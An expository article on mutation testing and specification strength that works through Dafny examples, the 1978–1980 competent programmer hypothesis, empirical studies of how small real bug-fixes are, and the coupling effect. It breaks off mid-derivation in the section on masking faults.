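# The competent programmer hypothesis and mutation-based measures of specification strength

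## What makes a test suite or a specification strong

Mutation testing is a way to judge the checks that people run on software. A tool makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, and counts how many the check rejects. Researchers developed it in the 1970s to judge test suites and later applied it to formal specifications, the precise statements of required behaviour that a verifier compares with a program. It relies on the competent programmer hypothesis, the assumption that a program is correct or close to a correct one. That assumption dates from when people wrote programs by hand. Automated search and trained models now write many programs, so it is no longer obvious what it shows when a check rejects most of the faulty copies.

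### Programs, checks and proofs

An implementation is the program or circuit being judged, whoever or whatever produced it. A test suite is a collection of test cases, each of which runs the implementation on one input and compares the result with an expected one. A specification is a formal statement of what the implementation must do. For a single procedure, it usually consists of a precondition, which states what must be true of the inputs before the procedure starts, and a postcondition, which states what must be true of the result when it ends. For example, a square-root procedure might have the precondition that the input is a perfect square and the postcondition that the result squared equals the input. Test suites and specifications are both checks, because each accepts some implementations and rejects the others.

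A test suite covers only the inputs in it. The survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* (Zhu, Hall and May, 1997) begins with Edsger Dijkstra's 1972 remark that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that there are none. A proof, by contrast, covers every input that the precondition allows. Dafny, a programming language built for such proofs, lets a programmer write preconditions and postconditions next to the code, and its verifier tries to prove that the code meets them.

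Such a proof shows that the code satisfies the specification, but not that the specification is the right one. For example, the square-root postcondition above accepts −2 for the input 4. In the lecture slides *Comparing procedure specifications*, Ernst calls it meaningless to say only that a program is correct, since a program can be correct only relative to some specification. According to the introductory guide to Dafny, the proof shows that the code matches its annotations, assuming that the annotations are correct.

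The gap has turned up in real verified systems. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, describe IronFleet, a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. IronFleet carried out each request exactly once, even if the request arrived twice, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues introduced a bug with a small patch that stopped the system from removing duplicates, and the patched system still verified.

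### Strength as a comparison of sets

There are two precise definitions of what makes one check stronger than another, and people often use the same word for both. The older definition is logical. MIT's *Designing Specifications* (2023), a course reading, describes every possible function as a point in a space and a specification as the region containing the implementations that satisfy it. Specification S2 is stronger than S1 if the implementations that satisfy S2 are a strict subset of those that satisfy S1.

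A specification S2 is at least as strong as S1 if its precondition is no stricter than that of S1 and its postcondition is no looser on the inputs that S1 covers. For example, a specification for a procedure that finds a value in an array and returns its position might have the precondition that the value occurs exactly once. Relaxing this to "at least once", with any matching position allowed as the result, strengthens the specification because implementations must handle more inputs correctly, so fewer satisfy it. Requiring the lowest matching position strengthens it again, this time through the postcondition.

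Many pairs of specifications cannot be ranked by strength. Suppose another version has no precondition, allows any matching position, and requires −1 when the value is absent. It covers more inputs than the lowest-position version but constrains the results less, so neither set of implementations contains the other. Two test suites with different cases may also be incomparable, although adding a case to a suite can shrink the set of programs that pass and never enlarge it.

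A stronger specification is not always better. Every result satisfies the postcondition "true", which is the weakest possible. The postcondition "false" with no precondition is at the other extreme, and Ernst describes it as so strong as to be useless, since nothing can meet it. A programmer wants a specification between the two that accepts the intended implementations and no others. A specification is weak if some unintended implementation satisfies it.

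Silva and colleagues define strength without referring to intentions, which are hard to compute with. They call a specification strong if it admits exactly one result for every input that the precondition allows, and weak if it admits more than one result for some such input. A tool can prove strength by calling the procedure twice on equal inputs and showing, from the specification alone, that the results must be equal. To prove weakness, it needs a second implementation that also verifies against the specification and an input for which the two implementations give different results.

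This definition can disagree with what the programmer wanted. The specification that allows any matching position counts as weak, even if its writer meant to leave the choice open. A specification can also count as strong because it allows only one result for each input, even when that result is wrong. Among 218 methods whose specifications people had labelled by hand, Silva and colleagues found one specification that determined a unique behaviour, but not the behaviour the task description called for.

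### Strength as a share of wrong programs

Comparing the sets of programs that two specifications accept can show which is stronger, but not by how much. Infinitely many programs usually satisfy a specification, so we can't simply count them. Strength in the measured sense is therefore based on how many programs a check rejects from a finite sample of wrong ones. Zhu and colleagues define such measures for test suites as functions that take a program, a specification and a set of tests and return a number between 0 and 1. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to postconditions in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?* The postcondition "true" is correct for every program, but it scores zero because no wrong program violates it.

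In mutation testing the sample consists of mutants. A mutant is a copy of the implementation with a small deliberate change, and a mutation operator is a rule that makes such changes, for example by replacing one comparison sign with another or by deleting a statement. Only valid mutants count, meaning those that compile. A check kills a mutant if it rejects it; otherwise the mutant survives. Some mutants survive because the check is weak. Others are equivalent mutants, which behave exactly like the original on every input, so that no correct check could kill them. The mutation score leaves these out:

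mutation score = killed mutants / (valid mutants − equivalent mutants)

Subtracting the equivalent mutants is difficult because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. In practice, people inspect the surviving mutants or leave the equivalent ones in the count. Leaving them in can noticeably lower the score when there are few mutants. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, works through four mutants of a program that converts line endings. The test suite kills one of the four, a score of 25%. One of the survivors is equivalent, and excluding it raises the score to 33%.

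DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs hosted on Hugging Face, includes a smaller example that can be worked completely by hand. The method returns the larger of two whole numbers by returning a if a ≥ b and b otherwise. One test checks that the inputs 5 and 3 give 5, and a second checks that 3 and 5 give 5. Here are four mutants of the method's condition, judged by the first test alone and then by both tests together.

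| Condition in the mutant | Result of the mutant | First test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | the larger number, as before | survives | survives |
| a < b | the smaller number | killed | killed |
| true | always a | survives | killed |
| a = b | always b | killed | killed |

The first mutant is equivalent to the original because the two return different variables only when a and b are equal, so the returned value is always the same. That leaves three mutants in the denominator. The first test alone scores 2/3, and the two tests together score 3/3.

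A program that ignores its inputs and always returns 5 also passes both tests, so the suite is poor despite its perfect score. A weak specification can also get a perfect score. The method's two postconditions require the result to be one of the two inputs and to be at least as large as each of them. Together they allow exactly one result. Without the first postcondition, the second still kills all three mutants, because each of them sometimes returns the smaller number, but it also accepts a program that returns |a| + |b|. The shortened specification is therefore strictly weaker logically than the full one, but both get the same score with these mutants. This is because the mutants only ever return a or b, so none of them violates the deleted postcondition.

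Silva and colleagues found the same divergence between mutation score and strength on a larger scale. Their tool could not automatically determine whether the specifications of 324 Dafny methods were strong or weak in their sense, but it did compute mutation scores for them, without removing equivalent mutants. Further work settled every case. Of the 72 strong specifications, 61 had scored below 100% because equivalent mutants had survived. Of the 252 weak ones, 21 had scored exactly 100% because no operator had produced a mutant that satisfied the specification. These 324 methods were the ones the automatic search had left unresolved from a collection of 3,910, so we can infer little about ordinary code from the proportions. The results do show that both kinds of error occur outside toy examples.

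### The common-elements method

Amaral, Mendes and Campos (2025), in *MutDafny*, a study of a mutation tool for Dafny, open with a method that should return the elements common to two arrays. The code starts with an empty list and goes through the first array. Whenever an element also occurs in the second array and is not yet in the list, the code appends it. The specification has no precondition and two postconditions:

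- if x is in the result, then x is in both arrays;
- no element occurs twice in the result.

The code is right, and Dafny proves that it meets the specification. The problem is the word "if" in the first postcondition, which excludes wrong elements from the result but doesn't require the right ones. For the arrays [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], the specification accepts five results: [], [2], [3], [2,3] and [3,2]. Only the last two contain both shared values. With three shared values, it would accept 16 results, of which six are right. The empty list satisfies both postconditions for any arrays, so a method that always returns an empty list also verifies.

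The language model GPT-4 wrote a method for finding the common elements of two arrays, along with its specification. Human reviewers labelled the specification strong, although it does not require every shared element to appear in the result. Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, caught this flaw by altering the expected results of tests, without using the program. Lahiri's script changed each test's expected result in up to five ways and measured the share of altered results that the specification rejected. One test has the arrays [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], whose common elements are 4 and 5. The specification accepted both [4] and [5] as results, and it scored 0.6. Changing "if" to "if and only if" in the first postcondition fixes the flaw.

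This affects how far human judgement can be used to check such scores. For the 64 specifications that Lahiri's script could handle, the scores mostly matched the reviewers' labels, with strong specifications scoring above 0.66 and weak ones below. In at least three of the disagreements, the label was wrong. *Can LLMs Reason About Program Semantics?* (2025) also compared a mutation-based score with human labels and concluded that the score was reliable, but it used only 20 specifications, eight of which annotators had judged complete, and such labels can be wrong.

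Mutants of the code expose the same weakness, along with a complication. Consider four of them:

- Delete the block that appends elements. The method now always returns the empty list, and the mutant survives.
- Append an element if it occurs in the second array *or* is not yet in the list. For [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] the result now contains 1, which breaks the first postcondition. Killed.
- Drop the test for elements already in the list. For [2,2] and [2] the result is [2,2], which breaks the second postcondition. Killed.
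- Put each new element at the front of the list instead of the end. The result for [1,2,3] and [2,3,4] is [3,2] instead of [2,3], and the mutant survives.

The score is 2/4. The repaired postcondition also kills the first mutant, which raises the score to 3/4. The last mutant survives, and because its output differs from the original's, it is not equivalent and the formula counts it against the specification. Yet it is a correct solution, since the task does not fix an order, and only a specification that rejects correct programs could kill it. Under the definition in *DafnyCert*, the repaired specification would still be weak because of this mutant. Whether that is a defect depends on whether anyone cares about the order, which cannot be determined from the code.

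The score also depends on which mutants are in the sample. If the sample leaves out the deleted block and the harmless reordering, the original, unrepaired specification kills every remaining mutant and scores 100%, even though it accepts a method that always returns nothing. *Fault-Based Testing* argues that a partial score from a sample of mutants is meaningful only to the extent that the mutants model how often actual faults occur, an assumption it calls implausible. Endres and colleagues doubt that fixed mutation operators model real bugs. Such mutants differ from the original in one or two places, whereas a person's faulty program may be built quite differently, with another kind of loop or other library calls. For their own sample, they had language models attempt each task and kept the attempts that failed at least one test.

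The logical sense of strength requires no sample of wrong programs, but it doesn't produce a number. To get a number from the measured sense, someone has to supply wrong programs and decide whose errors they should resemble.

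## The competent programmer hypothesis

Mutation testing samples wrong programs that differ only slightly from the implementation. The traditional reason is the assumption that competent programmers write programs that are correct or nearly correct. If the implementation is wrong, a correct program should therefore be close to it. If the tests reject every nearby program, the implementation is the only remaining candidate for a correct one.

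DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) made this assumption when they proposed mutation testing in *Hints on Test Data Selection*. They wrote that programmers have one great advantage: "they create programs that are close to being correct". Ahmed, Stein and colleagues (2021) point out in *A new perspective on the competent programmer hypothesis* that the 1978 paper offered no proof of this. The 1978 abstract presents only the coupling effect, the claim that tests which detect all simple faults also detect most complex ones. By 1980 the assumption had a name and a formal statement.

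### From passing tests to correctness

Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, start from the conclusion that a tester would like to draw. Let P be a program, f the function it should compute, P* the function it actually computes, and D a finite set of test inputs. Ideally, D would justify this inference:

if P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P* = f.

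Except for trivial classes of programs, no algorithm can decide whether a given D does so. Budd and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker conclusion:

if P(x) = f(x) for every x in D, then P* = f or P is "pathological".

A program is not pathological if its author was a competent programmer who "had a good understanding of the task to be performed". Such a program is either correct or close to a correct one. Formally, the competent programmer hypothesis is that either P* = f or some program Q close to P has Q* = f, where P* and Q* are the functions that P and Q compute and f is the intended function.

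Let Φ be the set of programs close to P. The test data must now meet two conditions:

- P gives the right result on every input in D;
- every Q in Φ either computes the same function as P or gives a different result from P on at least one input in D.

The second condition means that the tests kill every member of Φ that is not equivalent to P. Under the hypothesis, P must then be correct. Either P or some Q in Φ is correct, and if it is P, there is nothing left to prove. If it is Q, then P and Q both give the right result on every input in D, so they agree on all of D. By the second condition, Q is therefore equivalent to P, and since Q computes f, so does P.

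The argument works for any Φ, so its conclusion depends on whether Φ contains a correct program. Suppose the program under test is the earlier one that always returns 5, which passes both tests of the method for the larger of two numbers. Changing its one token makes it return another constant or one of the inputs, and the two tests kill all of these variants, so the mutation score is perfect even though the program is wrong. The proof's only false assumption here is that a correct program is one token away from "return 5", which is therefore a pathological program in the terminology of 1980.

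Even when the hypothesis holds, someone has to find the test data. Theorem 1 of Budd and colleagues limits when this can be automated, because an automatic method for generating a suitable D for P would also provide a way to decide whether P is equivalent to any given Q in Φ. The procedure is to generate D and run both programs on it. They are equivalent exactly when they agree on all of D, because D kills every member of Φ that is not equivalent to P.

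Since equivalence is undecidable for most interesting programming languages, no general method of this kind can exist if Φ is the whole language. If Φ is finite, suitable test data always exist, because one well-chosen input for each inequivalent member is enough. However, it is hard to find those inputs and to know when to stop searching, since any surviving mutant may be equivalent.

Budd and colleagues conclude that Φ has to capture very special properties of being close to the original. They work this out for decision tables, which are simple programs made of rules. Each rule specifies which conditions must be true, which must be false and which don't matter, and lists the actions to take. Suppose a rule requires condition 1 and ignores condition 2. If a mutant requires both, it is equivalent to the original exactly when condition 1 always implies condition 2. For some choices of conditions,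 no algorithm can decide whether this implication holds, so equivalence is undecidable even in this small language. For their positive results, Budd and colleagues assume that equivalence is decidable.

Their Φ for decision tables contains every consistent table with the same conditions and actions, even one in which every rule is different, so "close" doesn't have to mean a small number of edits. They also treat a class of recursive LISP programs, for which Φ is infinite. For this class, they state that if P passes the tests, either P is correct or nothing in Φ is, and that the hypothesis is needed to exclude the second possibility.

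### Versions of the hypothesis

The strongest version of the hypothesis is that a whole program of any size is textually close to a correct one when its author first finishes it. Gopinath, Jensen and Groce (2014), in *Mutations*, call this "fairly obviously incorrect for large programs". They argue that mutation testing needs only a weaker version, in which each fault can be repaired with a small change, whatever else is wrong with the program.

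This is easier to believe, but it no longer supports the proof by elimination. If a program contains 50 faults of one token each, the correct program is 50 tokens away, and tests that kill every one-token variant provide no direct evidence about it. The argument then requires the coupling effect or a much larger Φ.

The lecture slides *Mutation Testing* (Wong, 2013) give a definition that covers the case of many faults, in which a program is either correct or differs from a correct one by "a combination of simple errors". Unless the number of errors is limited, this definition fits every program, competently written or not, because enough insertions and deletions of single tokens can turn any text into any other.

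The versions also differ in how many programs they cover. Budd and colleagues apply the hypothesis to the program under test, as the proof requires. Ahmed and colleagues state it for most programmers and interpret it as a claim about most bugs. A claim about most bugs can make it likely that a program that passes is correct, but it cannot prove that any particular program is.

Closeness may also refer to behaviour instead of text, so that two programs are close if they give the same results on nearly all inputs. This is arguably what users care about, but it makes a poor Φ. If Φ contained every program that differs from P on a single input, D would have to contain every possible input, because a program that differs from P only at x is killed only by a test at x. Closeness in text avoids this problem because a program has only finitely many variants that differ from it by a few tokens, provided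 that the set of available names and constants is finite.

The competent programmer hypothesis does not imply that mutants resemble the faults programmers make, though people often take it to. Shape of Code's *Mutation testing its days in the limelight are over* (2021) raises the question of how far mutation operators represent programmers' mistakes, and notes that researchers often answer it by citing the hypothesis. But the hypothesis only limits the distance between P and a correct program, and doesn't specify which kinds of mistakes separate them. If programmers nearly always went wrong by forgetting a function call, for instance, their programs would be close to correct, but a tool that only swapped arithmetic signs would produce no fault like theirs. Conversely, every mutant could resemble some real fault even if large programs contained so many faults that none of these programs was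 close to correct.

### Which programs are pathological?

One of the programs that Budd and colleagues studied decides whether a year is a leap year. It comes from an article by Geller in *Communications of the ACM*. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4 but not by 100, or if it is divisible by 400. With Y for the year, % for the remainder after division, and "and" taking precedence over "or", the correct condition is:

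Y % 4 = 0 and Y % 100 ≠ 0 or Y % 400 = 0

Geller's version had "or" in place of the "and", "=" in place of "≠", and "and" in place of the "or". Every multiple of 400 is also a multiple of 4, so the second half of that version never changes the result, and it wrongly classifies 1900 as a leap year.

The table compares this error with five invented ones. The third column counts the tokens to insert, delete or replace to reach the correct condition above, though another correct condition may be closer. The last column counts the wrong answers for the years 2000 to 2399.

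| What went wrong | Resulting condition | Tokens to change | Years wrong out of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistyped operator | Y % 4 = 0 and Y % 100 = 0 or Y % 400 = 0 | 1 | 99 |
| Geller's version | Y % 4 = 0 or Y % 100 = 0 and Y % 400 = 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Missing branch | Y % 4 = 0 and Y % 100 ≠ 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Misread requirement | Y % 4 = 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Table of tested answers | Y = 2000 or Y = 2024 | 12 | 95 |
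| Body that does nothing | false | 17 | 97 |

The two kinds of distance are largely unrelated here. The program with the mistyped operator has the smallest change to its text, but it gives more wrong answers than any other program in the table, including the one that always answers "false". It is still the standard example of a program that is not pathological, because a single replacement repairs it.

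Geller's version is pathological if Φ extends to one token but not if it extends to three, even though the programmer's competence is the same in both cases.

The missing branch shows that direction matters as well as distance. A mutation tool can easily delete the clause about 400 from the correct condition, but it would have to add the clause to the faulty one, and common mutation operators hardly ever add code. The hypothesis requires the correct program to be in the Φ of the faulty program. With these operators it is not, although the faulty program is in the Φ of the correct one. Budd and colleagues regard missing paths and missing clauses as probably the hardest errors for any testing method, because the method has to guess at something that is not in the program.

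The programmer who wrote the fourth program believed that every fourth year is a leap year, as in the Julian calendar, and the text is exactly what they intended. *Foundations of mutation analysis* (2014), a post about the findings of Gopinath and colleagues, distinguishes a mistake, which is a problem in the programmer's idea of the program, from a fault, which is a problem in its text. Here the problem is entirely a mistake, whereas Geller's version may have come from a slip. The two programs give the same answer for every year, so their behaviour cannot show whether a mistaken belief or a slip was the cause.

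The verbal and formal definitions of "pathological" differ in this case. A programmer who misreads the requirement lacks a good understanding of the task, so the 1980 wording excludes the program from the hypothesis however small the repair. Under the formula, exclusion depends only on whether Φ contains a correct program. The exclusion under the 1980 wording is substantial, because *Hints on Test Data Selection* had listed failure to understand a requirement among the main classes of error. If the same programmer also writes the expected results, the tests will repeat the misreading and treat 1900 as a leap year, and the program will pass.

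The fifth program is the only one in the table that passes all four tests, for the years 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. It differs from the correct text as much as the program based on a misread requirement does, and no one who understood the task would offer it as a solution. It is therefore pathological whether judged by the author's competence or by a Φ of a few tokens. But it is wrong for slightly fewer years than the program with the mistyped operator, so a purely behavioural measure that accepts the typo must accept this program too.

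In the leap-year example, a body that does nothing is far from correct, but that distance depends on how one counts. Deleting a single block from the correct common-elements method leaves a program that always returns the empty list. The two programs are one deletion apart, although turning the second back into the first means writing nearly all of the method's logic. A competent programmer might leave such a body as a placeholder, but would not call it finished.

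### How small human faults are

DeMillo and Mathur made the first empirical study of the question in 1990, using 296 errors in the typesetting program TeX. Gopinath and colleagues report that 21% of these errors were single-token changes. In 1996, Daran and Thévenod-Fosse compared 12 faults in a student's program with 24 mutants. Their result was 85%, which Gopinath and colleagues describe as the share of mutants that resembled real faults, and Ahmed and colleagues as the share of bugs that were simple. On either reading, 12 faults from one program are weak evidence.

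Gopinath and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, collecting the revision histories of more than 5,000 GitHub projects written in C, Java, Python or Haskell. They removed comments and formatting differences, compared successive versions token by token, and drew 240 random samples of 1,000 patches each. A third of the samples contained only bug-fixes, a third only other changes, and a third both. To tell bug-fixes from other patches, they labelled 4,800 patches by hand and trained a classifier on 4,000 of them. It classified 79% of the remaining 800 correctly.

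They measured the size of a change as the average of the number of tokens added and the number removed, so replacing one token with another counts as one. The figures below are for bug-fixes. The fourth column is the total for changes that fell into any of their classes of mutation operator.

| Language | Mean size in tokens | Size of one token or less | In some operator class | One binary operator for another |
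|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4.2 | 30% | 38% | 0.06% |
| Java | 4.2 | 24% | 38% | 0.01% |
| Python | 4.4 | 19% | 38% | 0.02% |
| Haskell | 4.5 | 35% | 13% | 0.01% |

They conclude that a typical fault involves three to four tokens and seldom matches a traditional mutation operator. "Seldom" is a little strong for three of the four languages, where more than a third of the changes fell into some operator class, but most of those changes replaced one variable with another. Hardly any of the fixes swapped one arithmetic or comparison operator for another, as a textbook mutant does. This may be partly because programmers notice such slips at once and fix them before committing the code, and the study could count only faults that were committed and later fixed.

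The study measured each stretch of changed text separately, and one patch may contain several. Only about a quarter of the bug-fixes in C and about half of those in Haskell were confined to one place, so the full repair of a bug is often larger than four tokens. Bug-fixes were also almost the same size as other changes (4.19 tokens against 4.17 in C), so the figure may reflect how people edit code in general more than the mistakes they make.

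The size of Φ grows very quickly with distance, even over a few tokens. If a program has 100 tokens and each has ten possible replacements, there are 1,000 variants one token away, about 162 million exactly three tokens away, and about 39 billion exactly four tokens away. Mutation tools work almost entirely at a distance of one. If faulty programs written by humans are usually three or four tokens from the correct program, then the correct program is usually outside the set that the tools eliminate, and the proof from 1980 doesn't apply to the tools as they stand.

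Ahmed and colleagues object to counting tokens because a single mutation can change several tokens, and because people often mix unrelated edits into a bug-fix, which makes the fix look larger than the bug. They also think it too strict to require that one mutation reproduce a bug, so they studied how many mutations it takes. They took 835 bugs from 17 projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs and their fixes. They counted each changed file separately and left out those that the tools could not process, which gave them 1,011 pairs of a fixed and a faulty file.

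They turned each file into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the code fit together. A search algorithm started from the tree of the fixed code and applied mutations one at a time, giving priority to those that brought it closer to the tree of the faulty code. If the search reached the faulty tree, the mutations had reproduced the bug exactly, and the number of mutations measured how far the bug was from correct code. If the search got stuck, they recorded how much of the difference between the trees it had covered. They ran the search with the default operators of PIT, a widely used mutation tool for Java, then added PIT's optional operators and finally five of their own. One of these five could delete any method call, and another could replace any name with a different valid one.

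| Operators | Rebuilt in full | Rebuilt in part | Not rebuilt at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIT default | 24 | 287 | 700 |
| With PIT's optional operators | 29 | 300 | 682 |
| With five further operators | 75 | 717 | 219 |

Even the largest set rebuilt only 7% of the faulty files in full. The sequences that did so had at most four mutations, except for one with 16, while partial sequences had as many as 55. About two thirds of the roughly 4,400 mutations in the largest set's sequences deleted a method call, and nearly all the others changed a name, so the common errors in the faulty files were missing calls and wrong names.

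Ahmed and colleagues estimated how many mutations a complete sequence would need by dividing the number of mutations made by the share of the difference they covered. A sequence of three mutations that covers half of the difference counts as six. On this estimate, half of the bugs need nine mutations or fewer, and 70% need 21 or fewer. They conclude that the hypothesis seems to be true, since most bugs are only a few mutations away from correct code, and that the standard operators are the wrong ones for reproducing these bugs.

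The first half of this conclusion is weaker than the second. The estimate covers only the files on which the search made some progress. Including the 219 on which it made none lowers the share within nine mutations from half to about 39%. Ahmed and colleagues had said beforehand that bugs that could not be reconstructed at all would contradict the hypothesis, but afterwards they attributed the failures to the mutation operators, which cannot insert a new method call or wrap statements in a new condition. That explanation is plausible, because a bug consisting of one extra method call is simple, yet the search could not reproduce it. But it also means that the experiment could hardly have counted against the hypothesis. They concede that their data would be strong evidence against the hypothesis under the strict reading, and that nobody has established what developers regard as a small variation.

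Both studies measure the distance between a recorded bug and its repair, so their results apply to the version of the hypothesis about single faults. Neither measures how far a whole program is from being correct, which would require knowing all of its faults. The studies also don't cover first drafts, or programs that were thrown away because the programmer had badly misunderstood the task.

### Similar text and similar behaviour

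If mutants rarely look like human faults, one remedy is to make them more similar, and several research groups have trained models on past bug-fixes to do this. In *Syntactic Versus Semantic Similarity of Artificial and Real Faults*, Ojdanic, Garg and colleagues (2023) tested whether mutants whose text is closer to that of real faults also behave more like them. They used four tools to generate about 2.6 million mutants of the fixed code for 592 bugs from Defects4J. PIT applies simple rules, a second tool reverses the patterns that program-repair tools use, a third uses a neural network trained on bug-fixes, and the fourth uses a neural network to fill in masked tokens.

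They scored similarity in text with BLEU, a measure from machine translation that counts shared sequences of tokens. For behaviour they compared the tests that fail. If F₁ is the set of tests that the real bug fails and F₂ the set that the mutant fails, the similarity is:

|F₁ ∩ F₂| / √(|F₁| × |F₂|)

Suppose the bug fails two tests. A mutant scores 1 if it fails the same two tests and no others, 1/√2 (about 0.71) if it fails one of them and no others, and 0 if it fails only other tests.

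Textual and behavioural similarity were almost unrelated. The mutants textually most similar to the real bug had an average behavioural similarity of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the least similar and 0.41 for randomly chosen ones. For 417 of the 592 bugs, at least one mutant failed exactly the same tests as the bug. When Ojdanic and colleagues divided the mutants into quarters by textual similarity, the least similar quarter contained such a match for 55% of the bugs and the most similar quarter for 58%.

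One of their examples shows how this can happen. A method looks up an item and checks that it exists before using it. In the real bug, the check was missing and the code was a single line. An ordinary mutation tool keeps the check but replaces its condition with "true". The two versions' texts are quite different, with a BLEU score of 0.48 out of 1, but they behave identically because both use the item whether or not it exists.

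A mutant can therefore stand in for a human fault without looking like one, and the poor match that Gopinath and colleagues found does not show that mutation testing fails. They acknowledge that the lack of resemblance doesn't matter if tests that kill one-token mutants also detect real faults. But mutation testing is then justified by an observed connection between killing mutants and detecting real faults, and no longer by the closeness of programs to correct ones. The behavioural matches also depend on the tests that each project had. If a bug makes only one test fail, every mutant that fails only that test counts as a perfect match, even if the mutant and the buggy program behave differently on untested inputs.

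## The coupling effect

The proof by elimination needs tests that kill every inequivalent member of Φ, the set of programs close to the program P under test. Mutation tools try only a small subset of Φ, the mutants, which Budd and colleagues call μ. Even if Φ contains a correct program, that program is often outside μ, because most human faults are larger than a single mutation.

The coupling effect is the assumption that fills this gap. The 1980 paper states it as a question: if the test data D separate P from every mutant in μ that is not equivalent to it, do the same data separate P from everything else in Φ? If they do, and if P or something in Φ is correct, then P is correct. Both assumptions are needed, because without the coupling effect the correct program could be a member of Φ that the tool never generated, and without the competent programmer hypothesis it could lie outside Φ.

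Under the looser 1978 wording, the tests would detect *most* complex faults, a statistical claim that only experiments can support. The 1980 question was whether the tests would detect all of them, and Budd and colleagues answered it with a proof for a few very simple languages.

### The proof for decision tables

Each entry in a rule of a decision table is Y (the condition must be true), N (it must be false) or "ignore". A mutant replaces one "ignore" entry with Y or N. A table with n conditions and m rules has nm entries, so it has at most 2nm mutants. One test is enough to kill each mutant that is not equivalent to the original. A table with 20 conditions and 10 rules therefore has at most 400 mutants and needs at most 400 tests to kill them. The 20 conditions have more than a million combinations of true and false, and there are about 3.5 billion ways to write a single rule.

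Budd and colleagues proved that tests which kill these few mutants also rule out every other table in Φ, which here contains all consistent tables with the same conditions and actions. The proof assumes that every input matches exactly one rule of P, that each rule matches at least one input, and that no two rules have the same set of actions. Because of the last assumption, a test's result shows which rule produced it.

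Suppose that a table Q in Φ gives the same results as P on all the tests, and that the tests exercise every rule. Each rule of P then has a counterpart in Q with the same actions. Where P's rule requires Y, Q's rule cannot require N, because the test that exercises P's rule would then not match Q's. Where P's rule ignores a condition, the tests that killed the two mutants of that entry include one input with the condition true and one with it false. Both inputs match P's rule, so they must match Q's, and Q's rule must ignore the condition too. If one of the two mutants was equivalent, the rule's other conditions determine this one, and the entry makes no difference. Every rule of Q therefore accepts at least the inputs that its counterpart in P accepts. It cannot accept more, because P's rules cover all inputs and Q's rules may not overlap. Q is therefore equivalent to P.

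Requiring each rule to have distinct actions is a severe restriction. A table that only answers yes or no can have at most two rules, but a table for leap years needs four, two for each answer. Budd and colleagues point out that two rules with the same actions can be merged by adding at most one new condition. But this moves part of the logic into the condition. Since all tables in Φ share the same conditions, the tests no longer protect against a mistake in that part.

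Their counterexample shows what can happen without the proviso. The table below has four conditions and one action, which applies when conditions 1 and 3 have different values. The last row lists the tests that match each rule, each written as the values of the four conditions in order.

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition 1 | N | Y | N | Y |
| Condition 2 | ignore | ignore | ignore | ignore |
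| Condition 3 | Y | N | N | Y |
| Condition 4 | ignore | ignore | ignore | ignore |
| Action | do | do | don't | don't |
| Tests | NNYY, NYYN | YYNN, YNNY | NNNN, NYNY | YYYY, YNYN |

The eight "ignore" entries give 16 mutants, and the eight tests kill them all. For example, if rule 1 also required condition 2 to be true, the input NNYY would no longer match any rule. But a second table that carries out the action when conditions 2 and 4 differ also passes every test, because in all eight tests conditions 2 and 4 differ exactly when conditions 1 and 3 do. The two tables disagree on all eight other possible inputs. The tests therefore have a perfect mutation score and still accept a table that is wrong for half of all inputs. Budd and colleagues did not know whether a weaker proviso would be enough, or whether anything short of trying all 2ⁿ inputs could demonstrate correctness in such cases.

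They obtained a stronger result for LISP programs that only take a nested list apart and put pieces of it back together. If such a program does no unnecessary work, a single test distinguishes it from every other program of the kind. The tester gives every item in the list a different name, so the output shows where each piece came from. For their recursive LISP programs, finitely many mutants rule out an infinite Φ. But a recursive program checks several conditions in sequence, and the only way they found to confirm the order was to try every possible order, which means about 3.6 million for ten conditions.

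For FORTRAN, they had examples but no proof. In one, a routine that counts how many values fall into each of several intervals contains a planted error. It uses the upper limit of the range where it should use the number of intervals. A mutant of a different line compares a data value with 1 instead of with the upper limit. To kill the mutant, a tester needs a value that is below 1 but above the upper limit, so the upper limit must be below 1. The faulty routine then sets the number of intervals to zero or less and tries to use an array element that doesn't exist, which exposes the planted error. The mutant doesn't resemble the planted error, but both depend on the upper limit.

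### Faults that hide each other

Coupling fails when two faults mask each other, meaning that their effects cancel out on the tested inputs. Suppose a program should compute 2 × (x + 1), but one fault turns the plus into a minus and another turns the 2 into a 4.

| Program | Result for x = 3 | Result for x = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × (x + 1), correct | 8 | 10 |
| 2 × (x − 1) | 4 | 6 |
| 4 × (x + 1) | 16 | 20 |
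| 4 × (x − 1) | 8 | 12 |

A test with x = 3 kills each of the simple mutants but not the program that contains both faults. A second test with any other number kills that program, since 3 is the only input for which it gives the right answer.

Starting in 1995, Wah studied how often to expect such coincidences, using a model that treats a program as a chain of q functions, each of which maps the same finite set of n values onto itself, or nearly so. A faulty function is equally likely to be any other function on the set. The probability of missing a combination of faults is then about 1/n for a single test and about 1/n² for a pair of tests. In this model, the coupling effect weakens as the chain gets longer and becomes unreliable when q approaches n.

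Critics found Wah's model too simple, and Gopinath, Jensen and Groce list its main weaknesses in *The Theory of Composite Faults* (2017). The model assumes that a function's result has the same type as its input, but in real functions the types often differ. It also doesn't account for the fact that a mistake in a sorting routine will probably produce a slightly wrong sorting routine, and hardly ever a random shuffle. Finally, it assumes that any two faults can be separated into different functions, which is not always possible.

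Gopinath and colleagues replace the coupling effect with the composite fault hypothesis, under which tests that detect a fault on its own will, with high probability κ, still detect it when other faults are present. It doesn't require the tests to catch every simple fault, or the faults to be simple.

Their derivation splits a program f into two steps, g followed by h. One fault changes g into g′, and another changes h into h′. Suppose that a test with input i detects the first fault on its own. Then g′(i) must differ from g(i), or the rest of the program would have received the right value. The second fault masks the first on this test only if

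h′(g′(i)) = h(g(i)).

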